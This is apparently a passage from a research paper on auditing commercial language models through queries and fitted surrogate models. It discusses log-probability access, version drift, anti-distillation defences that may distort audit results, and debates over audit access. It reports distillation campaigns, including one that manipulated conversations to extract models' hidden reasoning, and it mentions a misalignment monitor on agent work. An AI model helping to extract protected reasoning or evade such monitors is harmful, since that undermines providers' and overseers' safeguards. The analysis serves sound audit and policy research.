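An auditor can usually buy queries to a commercial language model cheaply. Sending GPT-6.1 Sol 10,000 loan applications of 500 tokens each, and getting replies of the same length, would cost about $60 at the prices in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). But the interface may return only text. GPT-6 Astra, for example, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not provide log-probabilities.

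According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request log-probabilities from any GPT-6 model while its reasoning (the working it does before it answers) is switched on. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers reported similar problems with the GPT-5 family. One complained in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that they lost log-probabilities when they moved to GPT-5 mini. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, but lost them again when asking for replies in a fixed format, which an auditor would often want.

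Some recent models can still supply log-odds, but only when they answer without reasoning. If the bank runs the same model with reasoning on, the auditor has measured a different system from the one in use.

Alternatively, an auditor can estimate probabilities from repeated replies. In the earlier loan example, deleting the sentence about a permanent job lowered the log-odds of approval from 3.0 to 1.2. An auditor who can see output probabilities can measure that drop in two queries, but one who sees only approvals and refusals would need about 430 replies to each version of the application to measure it to within 0.5.

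### Models that change under the same name

OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company moved it to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. An auditor who collected answers under that name over several weeks could end up fitting one surrogate to two different models.

Names that refer to one particular model are safer, but the service behind them can still change. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired both models' understanding of images, but kept the same model names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced all these changes, so an auditor who read the notices could have refitted the surrogate. If a provider gives no notice, the auditor has to detect the change by repeating old queries, as Chlenski and colleagues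 did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

A service can also include safeguards outside the model. For example, while GPT-6 Astra does agent work, OpenAI runs a separate check for misalignment that can stop a conversation for review. A surrogate fitted to the service's replies approximates the combined behaviour of the model and its safeguards, so a change to either can make the surrogate out of date.

### How much querying commercial copying involves

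Fitting a surrogate to a language model's answers is a form of distillation, which AI companies are now trying hard to prevent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that trained models on Claude's replies. Together they made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

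In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a similar assessment in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They reported that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

MiniMax's campaign alone used 1,300 times as many queries as the largest budget in the benchmark of extraction methods, where even 10,000 queries did not produce a close copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. But the companies wanted useful abilities, such as coding and using software tools, and had no reason to reproduce Claude's mistakes, so their campaigns don't show how many queries a faithful copy would take. An auditor who wants to copy only loan decisions should need far fewer.

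Like an auditor, MiniMax had to deal with a changing target. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Another campaign targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that the operators manipulated conversations so that the models reproduced their protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

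Auditors with ordinary customer access to OpenAI's models normally see only a summary of the reasoning. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same student model separately on exact reasoning and on summaries with final answers. The student generally did better on cybersecurity tests after training on the exact reasoning. A surrogate fitted to what customers can see probably misses some of what determines the target's behaviour.

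### Why an honest audit can look like an attack

Anthropic's 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, roughly the number of queries that plain imitation needed in the BAFA trial. One account's volume may therefore look no different from that of an audit. Anthropic instead looks for heavy traffic on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. An auditor who sends thousands of loan applications that differ only in postcode or income would show the first two signs. The American agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, which an auditor with a deadline might also do.

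The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that each common method of extracting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a defence that combines training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The enforcement includes closing whole networks of connected accounts at once, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. An auditor who is mistakenly flagged could lose access halfway through an audit, along with any colleagues whose accounts appear to be connected.

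Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest outside researchers are likely to use the same routes.

### Defences that alter the answers

If a provider alters its answers instead of banning an auditor, the auditor might never know. The American agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation.

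Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of applicants in each of two groups. The provider mistakes the auditor for a distiller and reverses a share r of the decisions in one group, perhaps because the auditor's invented applications for that group look less natural. With a for the true approval rate, the auditor measures

a · (1 − r) + (1 − a) · r

If the provider reverses a share r of one group's decisions in its answers to the auditor, and r is 10%, the measured rate for that group falls from 80% to 74%. The auditor then reports a gap of 6 percentage points that doesn't exist in the decisions real applicants receive. If the provider instead reversed the same share of decisions in both groups, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2r, so a real difference of 10 points would appear as 8.

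*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several defences that alter outputs. One gives wrong predictions for inputs unlike those the model normally receives and leaves its predictions for ordinary inputs unchanged. This would especially harm an audit that uses a surrogate, because searches tend to produce unusual inputs. The auditor can normally discard a surrogate's mistakes by testing each probe on the target, but here the target's own reply would be wrong, and the auditor could record a fault that ordinary users would not encounter.

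Repeating each query, as Ajarra and Basu suggest, doesn't help if the provider gives the same false answer every time.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence against distillation that leaves each reply unaltered. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. Their method sets those numbers according to the meaning of the query and how many similar queries the account has already sent. A customer with one account gets replies as varied as usual. But if several accounts send the same prompt, they all get the same sequence of replies, so a distiller gains much less from having many accounts.

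Auditors who pool their results would have the same problem. If ten auditors each send the same prompt 100 times, they receive 1,000 replies but only 100 independent ones. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, they would think their estimate of its frequency was accurate to within 3 percentage points, but the true margin would be 10. They could avoid this by sending all the repeats from one account, but heavy use of a single account is easier to mistake for distillation.

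### Terms of service and safe harbours

Whether a provider's rules forbid a surrogate depends on how they define misuse. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that the Chinese campaigns breached their terms of service because they aimed to train directly competing models. A surrogate that predicts loan decisions does not compete with those providers' models. But OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation covers any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to help "train, reproduce, or improve another model". An auditor's surrogate reproduces part of the target, so under this definition the audit needs permission even if the auditor has good intentions.

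Researchers have proposed *safe harbours*, in which a provider promises not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. A safe harbour for ordinary testing might not cover building a surrogate. For that, the provider would also have to let auditors train a model on its system's answers, exempt their traffic from anti-distillation measures and guarantee them the same replies other customers would get.

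Such an exemption requires the provider to know which account belongs to the auditor. A dishonest provider could then give that account better answers, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. To guard against this, an ordinary customer could send a random sample of the auditor's probes and compare the replies. If the target's answers are normally stable and the provider has altered 10% of them, 29 comparisons would give a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. The auditor should agree on this check with the provider beforehand, since two accounts sending the same unusual prompts could look like a coordinated campaign.

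### The dispute over access

Deeper access would remove many of these difficulties, but researchers disagree about how much an audit needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone leave too much hidden. Auditors can test only a small share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on their guesses about which ones matter. They can't study a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on queries are often unreliable.

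A surrogate addresses one of these problems, because an auditor can use it to sort through millions of inputs and choose which to test. It can't separate the model from its filters or reveal a fault that the developer has hidden, because it learns from the same answers the auditor receives. It may also add error to the explanations. Casper and colleagues count attacks that transfer from another model among the techniques that need only queries, but consider attacks with full access more efficient and better at detecting unusual failures.

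They also describe *de facto white-box access*, in which an auditor can run any process on the target, including calculating gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its weights. Such access would provide most of what an auditor wants from a surrogate and give exact information about the target itself. The provider would also have less reason to fear that the auditor would leak the model.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it gives evidence that the auditor can definitively attribute to the system, while other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. For instance, a hiring tool's source code may not show how the trained model treats a particular applicant. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the system's design.

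The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes not enough, since they cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They suggest adding output probabilities or related open models where necessary, but think auditors often don't need access to everything. Casper and colleagues want audits that aim for a high level of scrutiny to use deeper access.

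Cen and Alur's argument from attribution applies to the target's replies, including those to probes chosen using a surrogate, but not to the surrogate's own predictions. The weakness of the COMPAS audit was that Tan and colleagues could not test their conclusions on COMPAS itself.

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by presuming, for example, that postcode makes no difference, then checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that. A surrogate can help the auditor choose what to test, but the auditor has to allow for the number of tests. Suppose the surrogate points to ten types of application in which postcode might matter, and the bank's model gives somewhat variable answers. The auditor sends the model new pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. For one type, 14 pairs get different decisions, and 12 of these favour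 the same postcode. If postcode made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single test, but with ten tests a simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the auditor needs more pairs before reporting a fault.

### Which auditors would still need a surrogate

A law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily give the auditor deeper access. Casper and colleagues observe that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access, and that companies have lobbied to limit it. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

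Among the laws that Cen and Alur survey, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems, but in some cases the provider can carry them out itself.

An auditor's access depends largely on who appoints them. Cen and Alur distinguish *external* auditors, whom the company hires, from *third-party* auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit organisations. An external auditor can negotiate for output probabilities, a version of the model that stays fixed during the audit, or secure access to the weights. An auditor who obtained all three would need a surrogate mainly when the target is slow or expensive to run.

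Regulators may have legal powers to demand similar access, and the Digital Services Act gives some researchers special access to data and systems. But a journalist who wants to check a hired auditor's conclusions may have only the public interface, with no exemption from the provider's defences against distillation.
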